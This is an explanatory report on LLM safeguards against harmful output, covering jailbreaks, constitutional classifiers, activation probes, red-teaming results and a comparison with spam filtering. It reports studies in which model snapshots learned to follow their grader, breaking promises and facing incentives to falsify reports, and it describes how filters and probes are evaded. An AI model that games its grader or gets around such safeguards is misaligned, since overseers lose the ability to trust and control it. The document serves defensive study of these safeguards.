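# Can Filtering and Alignment Training Make the Handling of Harmful LLM Output Routine?

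## What harmful output is, and what it would mean to handle it routinely

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. It is built on a neural network, a web of simple calculating units, and its answers depend on the strengths of the connections between those units, called weights or parameters. Developers don't set the weights by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes how training produces them in stages. In pre-training, which takes weeks or months, the network processes billions or trillions of examples, and its weights change until it has learned grammar, facts, programming languages and much else. In post-training, developers refine the model with chosen examples and feedback on its answers. They then build the model into a product. For instance, GPT-5 is a model,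 while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other software. Some protections against misuse are in the model, and others are in the software around it.

Training on so much material gives a model abilities its developers want and abilities they don't, and the two are hard to separate. A model that writes working code can also help write malware, and one that summarises scientific papers may help someone plan an attack.

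### Kinds of harm, and who causes them

Harmful output here means text, code or actions from a model that help someone do serious harm, or that harm the user directly. The definition includes actions because many models now work as agents, which run programs, use websites and create files with little supervision.

The gravest cases concern weapons. The law blog Inside Privacy, summarizing the same report, noted that models can produce laboratory instructions, troubleshoot experiments and answer technical questions that bear on biological and chemical threats. It is uncertain how much this raises the real risk, because building such a weapon involves practical obstacles that text can't remove. Several developers have still released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice build one. The next most serious cases concern cyberattacks. Anthropic,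 which makes the Claude models, lists ransomware, spyware and the sabotage of power and water systems among the uses that its filters should always block.

Other harms fall on particular victims. In its summary of the report, ASIS International, an association of security professionals, lists defamation, extortion, fraud, intimate images made without consent, and child sexual abuse material. Much of this is imagery, but language models can write abusive text and the messages a fraud depends on.

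Sometimes the victim is the user. In the system card published with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, which describes the model's testing, Anthropic reported that the model handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than its predecessors had. These failures did not involve an attack. The company largely dealt with the problem by changing the standing instructions the model receives in the Claude app.

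This is a narrower definition of harm than much of the research uses. *Guardians and Offenders* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 372 studies of harmful content and sorted it into toxic language, harassment, offensive language and bias. Most of the studies dealt with slurs, stereotypes and profanity, which are easier to label and test for. Good results on slurs are weak evidence of how well a model handles requests about weapons.

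The text alone also does not always show whether an answer is harmful. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a user who asks about the main weaknesses in national plans against biological attack. The answer could help a student or a civil defence official, but also someone planning an attack. Researchers call such knowledge dual use, and the most common example is knowledge of how to find flaws in software.

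Ordinary users mostly encounter harmful output by accident, when they ask an innocent question and get a biased or abusive reply, or when they are in distress and the model answers badly, while determined attackers seek it out. Ordinary requests are unrelated to the weak points of the safeguards, so a developer can sample them, count the bad answers and expect a similar rate next month. An attacker keeps whatever gets through, drops the rest and tries again, so the rate in ordinary traffic is a poor guide to what an attacker can obtain. Bengio and colleagues make the same distinction when assessing filters and other monitoring, which they judge to prevent many unintentional harms but to hold up less well against attacks tuned to defeat them.

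Many people fall between these two types. Some will give up after a model refuses their harmful request, but the research nonprofit FAR.AI, in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), expects most people with a malicious purpose to try several companies' models in turn.

### Safeguards and the ways to count their failures

Developers rely on two main kinds of safeguard, alignment training and filters. Alignment training, which is part of post-training, teaches the model which requests to answer fully, in part or not at all. Filters are separate systems that check a request before the model answers (an input filter) or the answer before the user sees it (an output filter). Most filters are classifiers, models that sort text into categories such as allowed and blocked.

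A jailbreak is a prompting method that gets past a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) distinguishes three grades of jailbreak by what they unlock. A minor jailbreak works only on requests that were probably harmless but that the filter blocked out of caution. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour. A universal jailbreak is a reusable method that works on most harmful requests in a domain, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks.

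Universal jailbreaks worry researchers most, because serious harm usually takes many steps. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's tests with most of the leading developers, Davies compares a universal jailbreak to a recipe that repeatedly yields accurate, harmful information, unlike a single toxic remark. Researchers define "universal" differently. FAR.AI counts an attack as universal if it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Perez and Sharma (2026) tested whether any attack could draw answers to all eight target questions in detail comparable to an undefended model's, and none did. An attack that won full answers to seven of the eight would meet FAR.AI's threshold but not theirs, so a report of "no universal jailbreak" should include its definition.

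Perez and Sharma's result came from more than 1,700 hours of red teaming, or authorised attempts to break a system's safeguards to measure and repair them. Results depend heavily on who makes the attempts. FAR.AI based its headline figures on a low-effort attacker using an automated toolkit, and found that expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold for some models.

The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that a given attack gets answered. A low average rate over many attacks can mislead, because one of those attacks may still work nearly every time. According to BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, the input and output filters introduced in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to under 5% in Anthropic's tests. BlueDot reports that Anthropic then offered $20,000 to anyone who could find a universal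 jailbreak within a week, and that one participant did, with several others close behind.

The number of attempts also matters. If each attempt at a request succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. When *p* is 1%, that chance is about 10% after ten attempts and 63% after a hundred. Real attempts are not independent, because attackers learn from their failures and some requests may never get through, but a success rate per attempt is still a different quantity from a success rate within ten attempts.

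The opposite error is the false positive, a harmless request or answer that the safeguards block. Its measured rate also depends on which requests are counted. Perez and Sharma's filters refused 0.05% of production traffic. Most people never ask about anything near the line between harmless and harmful, but those who do can be refused far more often. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, evaluators found that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks in one test of long practical assignments, after it flagged science questions as cybersecurity or biology.

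Developers also differ, even from one document to the next, over what counts as a false positive. In its July 2026 account of Fable 5's filters, Anthropic used the term for any harmless prompt that gets blocked, including those it blocks deliberately to leave a margin of safety. In the system card for the later Fable 5.1, Anthropic used it for uses that the filter "is not intended to block", which may exclude those deliberate blocks. The first definition is better for judging the downsides of safeguards, because the user loses the answer whether or not the block was intended.

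### Three things "routine" could mean

In the strictest sense, handling harmful output would be routine only if models never produced it. Hardly anyone who works on safeguards expects this. The UK government reported that, over two years of tests by its AI Security Institute, safeguards were improving but every system tested could still be bypassed in some way. Anthropic thinks it is "probably impossible" to make any model fully jailbreak-proof.

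An episode in June 2026 gave some idea of what the strict standard would mean in practice. Three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the US government imposed export controls on it, having learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed its safeguards and used it to identify some software flaws. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended the model for everyone until July 1. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* objected that a single narrow jailbreak should not force the recall of a model that served hundreds of millions of people, and that applying the same rule across the industry would essentially halt new releases. Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest in making that prediction, but it is hard to dispute if every system the British institute tested could be bypassed somehow.

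In a looser sense, handling harmful output is routine if the output occurs at a low, measured rate and a standard process fixes each failure when it is found. Email spam is handled this way. Filters miss some spam and block the occasional genuine message, but their operators update them, and nobody treats one missed advertisement as an emergency. Anthropic responded to the Amazon report in a broadly similar way. It trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and accepted that the classifier would also flag more harmless coding requests.

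The comparison with spam works only when each failure does little harm. A filter that misses one harmful request in ten thousand may be adequate for insults, but it could be useless for instructions that would let a small group cause mass deaths, where, as BlueDot Impact puts it, "just one successful jailbreak could prove catastrophic". This suggests using "routine" for the handling of ordinary cases but not the gravest ones. Anyone who takes this position has to say which cases count as the gravest, and whether a developer can guard against them by other means.

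### A working test, and three views

This report uses the looser sense of "routine". Handling harmful output is routine in this sense when standard controls deal with it, their failure rate is measured, their cost is known, repair is practised, and the remaining failures are tolerable. The report applies this test to each kind of harm separately, so the answer may differ from one kind to another.

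Each condition can fail separately. Controls are standard when any competent developer would know which ones to install. Bengio and colleagues judge that best practice is not yet settled and that developers' approaches vary widely. A failure rate means little without the kind of attacker, the number of attempts and the definition of a successful attack. The burden of filtering includes the computing power filters use and the harmless work they block. Repair requires someone to find the leak, tell the developer and see that it is closed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that companies can usually close a jailbreak once they hear of it, but that researchers have no safe and reliable way to tell them.

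Whether failures are tolerable depends on how bad the worst plausible leak is, what the same attacker could have obtained elsewhere, and how much risk a society will accept in return for using the models. The last is a value judgment, so measuring a filter's performance cannot determine it.

Few researchers or developers have explicitly asked whether handling harmful output can become routine. The three views examined here are therefore based on general statements about safeguards, and the people who made those statements might well describe their views differently.

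FAR.AI is the most hopeful. It says the defences that would close the known gaps already run in production at some companies, so weak security is "a choice, not a limit of technology". *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (2025) is pessimistic, arguing that defenders are mostly reacting to attacks that take very little effort to devise, in an arms race like the decades-long ones in computer security. Anthropic's position is in between. It expects jailbreaks to keep turning up, as software flaws do, and hopes to find and fix the serious ones before anyone can use them for harm.

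## How alignment training and filters work

All three views concern the same few components, and much of the disagreement is about what each component can and can't do. Developers keep some details secret for security reasons, but they have published the general design. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, is a convenient example because the company has described what happens when the model's filters flag a request.

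### One request from start to finish

Suppose a user pastes some code into Fable 5.2 and asks it to look for security flaws, a typical dual-use request. An input filter scores the request first. If the score is above the developer's chosen threshold, the system diverts the request instead of answering it normally. *Behold Mythos!*, a DeepLearning.AI article about the original Fable 5, lists the subjects that the model's classifiers flagged: cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, building advanced AI, and distillation, which means using one model's answers to train another.

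If the request gets through the filter, the model responds, and alignment training influences whether it answers fully, answers in part or declines. A partial answer might explain where the code is weak without supplying a program that exploits the weakness. The model produces a refusal in the same way as any other text, with no separate component choosing between answering and declining.

Further checks run while the model writes. The model produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and most products show the tokens to the user as they appear. A filter that waited for the full answer would delay every response, so modern output filters score the answer as it grows and can stop it partway through.

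When a filter flags a request, Fable 5.2 usually hands it to a weaker model instead of blocking it. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the model's product page, Claude Opus 4.8 takes over flagged questions about cybersecurity and Claude Opus 5 takes over those about biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that Anthropic chose Opus 5 because it is capable but weaker than Fable in biology, so it can't help a malicious user as much. A message tells the user that a less powerful model is answering. Handing off the request makes a false positive less disruptive, since the user still gets an answer, but it also makes the protection depend partly on what the weaker model can't do.

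Some safeguards operate after a conversation ends. By default, Anthropic keeps Fable conversations for 30 days for safety monitoring. Stored records let a developer look for patterns that checks on single exchanges would miss, such as an account sending hundreds of variations on a blocked question. This monitoring doesn't yet cover everyone, because eligible customers can use Fable 5.2 without any retention until Anthropic finishes a system to monitor data held on a business customer's own infrastructure.

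The filters also allow Anthropic to offer one model in two forms. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic describes Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model and invites organisations that do beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedicine to apply for Mythos. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, notes that the two differ only in their safeguards, which are more permissive in Mythos, mainly in those two fields. The extra restrictions on Fable are therefore in the software around the model, not in its weights.

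### How training teaches a model to decline

Pre-training does not teach a model to refuse requests, because a likely continuation of a question is an answer. To change this, developers first train the model on example conversations in which people or other models have written good replies to ordinary requests and refusals to dangerous ones. This makes similar replies more likely.

Examples only go so far, because it is easier to recognise a good answer than to write one. The next stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback. The model writes two answers to the same request, and a human rater picks the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, a second network that gives any answer a score *r*. In the usual formula, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

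1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))).

If the reward model gives two answers equal scores, it predicts that a rater is equally likely to prefer either one. If one answer leads by three points, the predicted chance that the rater prefers it is about 95%. The main model then writes large numbers of new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the main model produce high-scoring kinds of answer more often. If raters consistently preferred a polite refusal over instructions for making a poison, refusals of such requests will score well and the main model will produce more of them.

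Human ratings are slow and expensive to collect, and raters disagree, so developers have AI do much of the rating. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, people write a list of principles. The model drafts an answer, uses one of the principles to criticise the draft and rewrites it, and developers train the model on the rewritten answers. A model also makes the comparisons used to train the reward model, choosing the answer that better fits the principles.

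Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI described in 2024, teaches a model the content of the policy itself. It relies on reasoning models, which write out steps before they answer. Developers give such a model the relevant policy and have it work out how the policy applies to a request. They keep the best examples, remove the policy from the prompt, and train the model on what remains. The model learns to recall the relevant rules without being shown them and to apply them before it answers. This should help most with borderline requests, where resemblance to past examples is a poor guide.

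To teach a model to give partial answers, developers have to change what they reward. If the grader checks only whether the model refused a harmful request, the model learns either to answer in full or to refuse. For GPT-5, OpenAI had the grader judge the content of the answer, penalising harmful detail and rewarding safe answers for being useful. The model can then answer a question about a toxic chemical by covering safe storage and first aid but not production.

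### Why the result is a tendency and not a rule

All these methods shift the probabilities of a model's responses rather than writing a rule into its weights such as "if the request concerns nerve agents, refuse". Training makes a refusal likely in situations that resemble the training examples but guarantees nothing in others. Most products also choose each token partly at random, so a model may refuse a request once and answer it the next time.

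Deliberate attacks exploit the gap between familiar and unfamiliar situations. In tests by Perez and Sharma, for example, jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time against an unfiltered Claude model. This shows how little the training alone could do against people trying to get around it, though it doesn't measure how the model handled plain harmful requests. Google researchers Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) similarly write in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that current techniques for training a model to reject harmful requests are not robust enough on their own.

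As a network processes text, each layer computes a long list of numbers, its activations. Harmful requests tend to push these numbers in a consistent direction, which researchers call the refusal direction because it is associated with declining. *Reactivating Alignment* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that uses this direction. The defence keeps only the parts of a prompt that match the meaning of the emerging answer, then measures how far they push the activations towards refusal. It held the attack success rate to roughly 3% to 5% on two open-weight models. The models could evidently still recognise the harmful request once the surrounding text was removed, although their training had not prepared them for the disguised version. Both were small, older models with seven or eight billion parameters, and larger ones may be harder to mislead in this way.

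### Learning to please the grader

Reinforcement learning can also teach a model the wrong lesson. Developers hope that the grader gives high scores to the answers they want. But the model could learn to do whatever the grader rewards rather than what its developers intend, and its behaviour would look the same as long as the two coincide.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a way to test whether a model follows its grader or its developer. Researchers from OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, memos and textbooks. For one copy, the documents said that an automated grader favored one behavior and OpenAI's leadership favored the opposite. For the other copy, the researchers swapped the two preferences. If each copy does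 what its documents say the grader favors, the model is following the grader.

They applied this method to snapshots of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, from a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then choose between keeping the promise and finishing the task. An early snapshot broke the promise 40% of the time when the documents described the grader as rewarding task completion, and 24% of the time when they described it as rewarding honesty. For a late snapshot, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. A second task, which gave the model an incentive to falsify regulatory reports, produced a similar result.

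Another possible explanation is that later snapshots were better at absorbing the documents. To check this, Højmark and colleagues tested conflicts between several authorities over trivial matters of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the grader's influence increased as training went on. Behaviour changed comparatively little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as those between users and OpenAI's leadership, which counts against the alternative explanation. However, of the four sets that the researchers examined most closely, only two showed a clear increase in the grader's influence, while the other two showed a smaller and less certain one.

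The study bears on refusals because safety training often uses reinforcement learning too, although it did not test whether models refuse harmful requests, and its snapshots lacked the safety training that a released model would have. A model that has learned to satisfy graders might learn from safety training only that graders reward refusals in settings that look like tests. Højmark and colleagues argue that further training would struggle to correct this, since a model that correctly predicts the grader's verdict gets the full reward. They also review evidence from Anthropic that hints at the same problem in models it later released. A monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's activations found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the model wrote nothing about grading. In Claude Fable 5, unstated reasoning about graders increased during training.

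A separate classifier can block an answer regardless of why the model produced it, which is one argument for using filters as well as alignment training.

### Turning a written list into a filter

Training a filter takes thousands of examples of what to block and what to allow, and examples about weapons are scarce and dangerous to collect. *Constitutional Classifiers*, which Perez and Sharma published with colleagues at Anthropic in January 2025, described a way to generate them. Like constitutional AI, which trains the model itself, the method starts from a written list of principles or rules, but it produces separate filters.

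For chemical weapons, the forbidden categories on the list include acquiring, purifying and producing restricted chemicals, and the allowed ones include explaining high-school chemistry and listing common medicines. The list needs both because a filter trained only on forbidden examples tends to block anything near the subject. Developers then give the list to a language model that has not been trained to refuse requests. It writes questions covering every category, then harmful and harmless answers. To produce more examples, software translates and rephrases this material and combines it with known jailbreaks, and another model invents new attacks. The developers add ordinary harmless text and train the classifiers on all of it. If a new danger appears, they can edit the list and generate new examples.

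The input filter judges a complete request. The output filter has a harder task, because it has to judge an answer that isn't finished. After each token it estimates the probability *p* that the complete answer will turn out to be harmful, given the words so far. Its training examples carry only one label each, harmful or harmless, for the answer as a whole. For an answer of *T* tokens with label *y*, the training reduces the sum

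L(*y*, *p*₁) + L(*y*, *p*₂) + … + L(*y*, *p*_T),

where L is a penalty that grows as the estimate moves away from the label. (A further term preserves the classifier's general command of language.) In use, the system stops the answer as soon as any one estimate passes the threshold. It can't take back words that the user has already seen, so a single false alarm cuts off a harmless answer as surely as a steady run of them.

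The main results of 2025 came from two versions of the system. Perez and Sharma invited 405 people to attack an early prototype, offering up to $15,000 and setting ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. After an estimated 3,000-plus hours, no participant had got answers to all ten with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. One report initially appeared successful because a programming error let through up to 128 more tokens after the filter had triggered. The prototype also refused a great many harmless requests.

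The fall in jailbreak success from 86% to under 5% was measured on a later version, which covered chemical weapons only. Its filters raised the share of ordinary traffic refused by 0.38 percentage points, and running the model took 23.7% more computing power. No one had shown that a single system could be as robust as the prototype while keeping the added refusals and computing power as low as its successor did. A participant in Anthropic's later public challenge found a universal jailbreak.

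### Reading question and answer together

Further testing at Anthropic showed that the design could miss exchanges that were harmful only as a whole, because the input filter saw only the question and the output filter saw only the answer. Attacks that exploited this weakness also made the model less competent. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74% on a test of graduate-level science questions, but it scored 49% under one such attack and 32% under another. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Perez and Sharma took this variation as a warning that attackers could probably find methods that reduced the model's competence less.

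The researchers replaced both earlier filters with an exchange classifier, which judges the question first and then each new stretch of the answer in light of the question. It took 50% more computation to run. To compare the designs, the researchers counted high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that drew adequate answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. The exchange classifier had about half as many per thousand attempts as the earlier design. That comparison rests on two vulnerabilities in one system and 13 in the other, so the true ratio could be quite different.

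A two-stage cascade reduced the cost of filtering. A small classifier checks everything and passes whatever seems suspicious to a larger one, which makes the decision. The small classifier can be oversensitive because a false alarm only leads to a second check. It cost about a third as much to run as the larger one and passed on about 10% of traffic, so the cascade cost 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times as much as running the large classifier on everything. The first stage accounted for 77% of that cost, so the next saving had to come from that stage.

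Using probes for the first stage adds almost no computation, because the guarded model already computes its activations in order to answer. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the exchange is harmful. Perez and Sharma calculate that a probe for Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight Google model, needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A small separate classifier with four billion parameters needs about 8 billion, over 20,000 times as many.

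Such a simple device is only as good as its training, and labelling whole exchanges causes trouble. Two answers may begin with the same harmless paragraph before one of them turns dangerous. Ordinary training would push the probe to call that shared paragraph 50% likely to be harmful, which is wrong. Perez and Sharma made two changes. They averaged the probe's raw scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd word can't set it off. They also made the penalty at each position *t* depend on how strongly the averaged score *z*_t points to harm, using the weight

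*w*_t = e^(*z*_t) / (e^(*z*_1) + e^(*z*_2) + … + e^(*z*_T)),

where the sum covers every scored position in the exchange. A harmless opening gets a low score and so counts for very little, while a confident alarm in a harmless answer counts heavily. On about 7,000 recorded exchanges from earlier red teaming, the resulting probe let through about 1.4% of attacks, almost matching a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. It did flag more harmless science questions.

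The final system runs the probe on everything and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier. For those exchanges it combines the two scores almost equally. The combination works better than either part alone because the two make partly different mistakes. Perez and Sharma reported these results for the four designs:

| Design | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Production traffic refused |
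|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 100 | 0.0187 (13 in 695,000) | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 (2 in 226,000) | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.0088 (5 in 569,000) | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probes | 3.5 | 0.0051 (1 in 198,000) | 0.050% |

The 40-fold reduction in computing power that the researchers announced is relative to their own exchange classifier, which uses the most computing power of any design in the table. Relative to the separate filters, the reduction is about 29-fold, which is still enough to make computing power a minor consideration.

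The refusal rate of 0.05% comes from a month in which the filter scored real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without acting on the results. It counts every flagged request, including any that should have been blocked. The rate is far below the 0.38 percentage points of the 2025 system but slightly above the rates for the exchange classifier and the plain cascade, so the probes saved computing power but did not reduce refusals.

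Red-teamers made 198,000 attempts over 1,700 hours and found no universal jailbreak, even though an answer needed only half an unguarded model's level of detail to count. They did find one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to discover. At the rate of the older separate filters, they would have found three or four. If attempts were independent, that older rate would still give about a 12% chance of finding no more than one, so the improvement is likely but not certain.

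A universal jailbreak for the newer system may still exist, even though testing found none. The plain cascade had passed the same test, since no participant in the bounty programme answered all eight questions, but experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it using automated tools and substantial effort. The newer system's result is good evidence that it will stop skilled people who have a few dozen hours and a cash incentive, at least on the weapons questions it was built for. It is much weaker evidence about an expert team with more time.

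### Where probes fall short

A probe may pick up on superficial features of dangerous requests instead of the danger itself. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes on one public collection of harmful questions and tested them on others. Accuracy was close to perfect on questions like those in the training set, but at most 44% on unfamiliar harmful questions, and zero in one case. When the researchers replaced the dangerous object in a harmful question with an innocent one, such as a bomb with bread, and kept the rest of the wording, the probes still flagged most of the altered questions.

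These basic probes used one layer of the model and were trained on small public datasets. Anthropic's probe uses every layer and a much larger training set that includes many harmless questions on sensitive subjects. That should help, but it also makes a probe's quality depend on how well its developer has anticipated what users will send.

Google ran into this problem with long prompts. Kramár and colleagues trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in Gemini 2.5 Flash, which can accept about a million tokens. A linear probe that averaged its score over the whole prompt missed 99% of attacks placed among large amounts of ordinary code, because the harmless text diluted the signal. Taking the highest score anywhere in the prompt avoided the dilution but caused false alarms, since something in a million tokens is likely to look suspicious. One probe of this type flagged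 82% of long harmless prompts. The researchers settled on averaging scores over windows of ten tokens and taking the highest average. This method missed 3% of the long attacks and flagged about 1% of the long harmless prompts.

The number of attacks such a probe catches also depends on the threshold the developer sets. Google's researchers counted a false alarm on an ordinary prompt as ten times worse than a missed attack, because attacks are very rare in real traffic and false alarms would annoy many people. With that setting, combining the probe with a full language model, which handled the uncertain cases (about 8%), produced fewer errors than using either alone, although the margins of error were wide.

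The chosen probe did much worse against prompts that another model had rewritten to avoid detection, missing 42% of them. Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a classifier, missed 21%. Kramár and colleagues conclude that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. The probes they studied were applied only to the user's input, so a complete system could still catch some of these attacks by checking the model's answer.

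### What developers have deployed

The work at Google informed the probes that now run in public versions of Gemini. OpenAI's 2025 systems had a comparable structure. As Perez and Sharma describe them, a fast classifier identified whether a conversation touched on a dangerous subject such as biology, and if it did, a second classifier that used more compute examined it. Anthropic's first stage checks for signs of an attack, not just for a subject. Otherwise the three companies had much the same design, in which a check that used little compute ran on everything and selected a small share for closer examination.

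This is some evidence that filters are becoming a standard control, at least among the largest developers, but companies still have to keep adjusting them after installation. In describing its biology safeguards, Anthropic writes that a classifier has to learn which topics are in scope, and that tuning it takes time and repeated attempts. The list of guarded subjects is also changing. Anthropic has revised the Fable 5 safeguard that covers the development of advanced language models, so that it too now routes flagged requests to an Opus model.

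## The case that it can become routine

Some developers have already built safeguards that hold up well. In July 2026 FAR.AI ran the same attacks against the flagship models of four companies. It found hundreds of universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI argues that the companies with weaker safeguards could close the gap without a scientific breakthrough, because every weakness it found belonged to a known class of attack for which a defence already existed.

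Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, has worked for a decade on adversarial robustness, the study of how to make models withstand deliberate attempts to fool them, and for much of that time he argued that attackers had the advantage. In a podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, he said that defenders now seem to be ahead on one problem, stopping models from giving detailed help with harmful requests over many turns. He reasoned that an attacker who adds faint noise to a picture to fool an image classifier needs only one misclassification, while someone who wants help with a weapon needs the model to understand the request and keep cooperating for thousands of tokens, which gives a monitor more time to detect the misuse.

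### The steps of the argument

Safeguards need to be nearly perfect only for a fairly short list of harms, and there is some agreement about what belongs on it. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a safety index that covers only "near universally condemned harms", including weapons of mass destruction and threats to children. The index leaves out bias and manipulation, where the right answer is a matter of judgment.

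With a short list, a developer can also accept blocking harmless requests that come close to a forbidden subject, provided few customers make them. Gleave expects companies to do this in biology and to give separate access to the few people who need more. He doubts that it will work in cybersecurity, because attack code looks much like the ordinary programming that earns developers their money. Artificial Analysis' short list includes offensive cyber operations, so it has at least one hard case.

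For the harms on the list, defenders can stack safeguards. Gleave estimates that almost any well-made layer might catch 80% or more of attacks. Three layers that each caught 80% would let through 0.8% if their failures were unrelated, but he expects the failures to overlap and prefers a few strong layers to many weak ones. If he could have only one, he would choose a monitor that reads the model's answer and the reasoning it writes beforehand. Attackers can often disguise a request or an answer, but FAR.AI has found it hard to keep a jailbroken model's reasoning from revealing what it is about to do. His second layer would be training the model to reason about whether to refuse, which improves the decision and gives the monitor more to read.

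Defenders can also repair a separate filter quickly, because retraining it takes much less time and money than retraining a large model. A company can therefore close a jailbreak without changing the model, as Anthropic did after Amazon's report. Gleave says FAR.AI's own experts need weeks to find a universal jailbreak in the best-defended models. Attackers therefore have to spend more effort on each jailbreak and have less time to use it.

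Checking has also become cheaper. Computing costs and refusals limited the use of Anthropic's 2025 filters, but in *Constitutional Classifiers++* the company's researchers call their method "practical and efficient". A developer can no longer plausibly claim that checking every exchange is too expensive.

The last step in the argument is that other developers can copy what the leaders have built. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), FAR.AI's full report on its tests, attributes the strongest safeguards to more than a year of work. Anthropic deployed its classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI deployed layered defences with ChatGPT Agent that July. Both companies have published their general methods, which should spare others much of the trial and error. They have mostly kept their training data and code to themselves, although Gleave thinks companies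 in the same country could share lists of requests to refuse without losing much.

The best evidence that weak safeguards reflect a company's priorities comes from differences within a single product line. Expert-guided attacks found ten universal jailbreaks for biology in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5. In the other four domains that FAR.AI tested, the newer model did about as badly as the old one or worse. The developer could evidently harden a model in one domain, and Gleave suspects that chemical, nuclear and explosive weapons were never anyone's top priority. But he also suggests that dangerous biology is easier to separate from harmless biology than weapons chemistry is from ordinary manufacturing, which fits FAR.AI's argument less well. If he is right, some of the gap comes from the subject matter and would remain even if a company decided to close it.

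### A minimum standard for every developer

Copying strong safeguards matters because protecting one company's model does little good if attackers can switch to a comparable model that is easy to break. FAR.AI therefore wants a standard that applies to all leading models.

*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from the research organisation GovAI, finds no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards work or how they compare across models. Because it is hard to say how strong safeguards should be, Timm and colleagues define only a minimum. Under their Minimal Standard for Safeguards, no known or easily discovered attack from a specified family should reliably get a model to give usable help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons.

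The family consists of 67 techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, and software can combine them into more than 100 million attacks. The software that finds a weakness also produces examples for training a filter to catch it, so the researchers argue that easily found weaknesses are also easy to fix.

They recommend reaching the minimum by monitoring the model's reasoning and activations, adding independent input and output filters, and training the model not to let users override the developer's instructions. They also recommend testing attacks in combination, since a model may resist each technique alone but fail against several together. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems.

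FAR.AI notes that a model that meets the standard may still be insecure. The first version leaves out adaptive attacks, in which the attacker adjusts each attempt based on the last. These can be especially effective against well-defended models, but they cost too much to run on the scale of FAR.AI's test.

This decision also limits what the test can show about whether security is "a choice". FAR.AI used known kinds of attack, so it could find only known kinds of weakness. The results show that companies can stop common attacks and that some haven't done so, but not that existing defences would stop an expert with a new idea. Gleave himself says that someone who puts in enough effort can still find a universal jailbreak for all of these models.

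### How spam and card fraud became routine

Email providers and banks have spent decades dealing with adversaries who change their methods. They have reduced the abuse to a level that most people can tolerate, though they have not eliminated it.

Gmail blocks nearly 10 million spam emails a minute, according to Google's *Email that keeps your private information safe*, or about 14 billion a day. Dark Reading's *Google Blocks 231B Spam, Phishing Emails in Past 2 Weeks* reported a similar average of around 15 billion spam and phishing emails a day, which Google said was 99.9% of the total. The other 0.1% would be about 15 million a day, or roughly one every hundred days for each of the 1.5 billion users Gmail had in 2019. The real number of misses may be higher, since Google can count only those it learns about.

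Filtering on this scale depends on automatic scoring that costs very little per message. In 2019 Google said that a new machine-learning system was helping it block about 100 million more spam messages a day. According to a Google product manager cited in CircleID's *Gmail is blocking 100 million more spam messages every day with AI* (2019), such systems find patterns that human rule-writers miss and adapt quickly when spammers change tactics. They also weigh thousands of signals together, so one suspicious feature doesn't get a legitimate email blocked.

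The filters need constant updating. In a security whitepaper, Google reports that 63% of the malicious documents it blocks differ from one day to the next. Google claimed a block rate of over 99.9% in 2019 and still does, which suggests that years of work have gone into keeping pace with attackers. Users help by marking the spam that gets through, which gives Google a steady supply of labelled examples.

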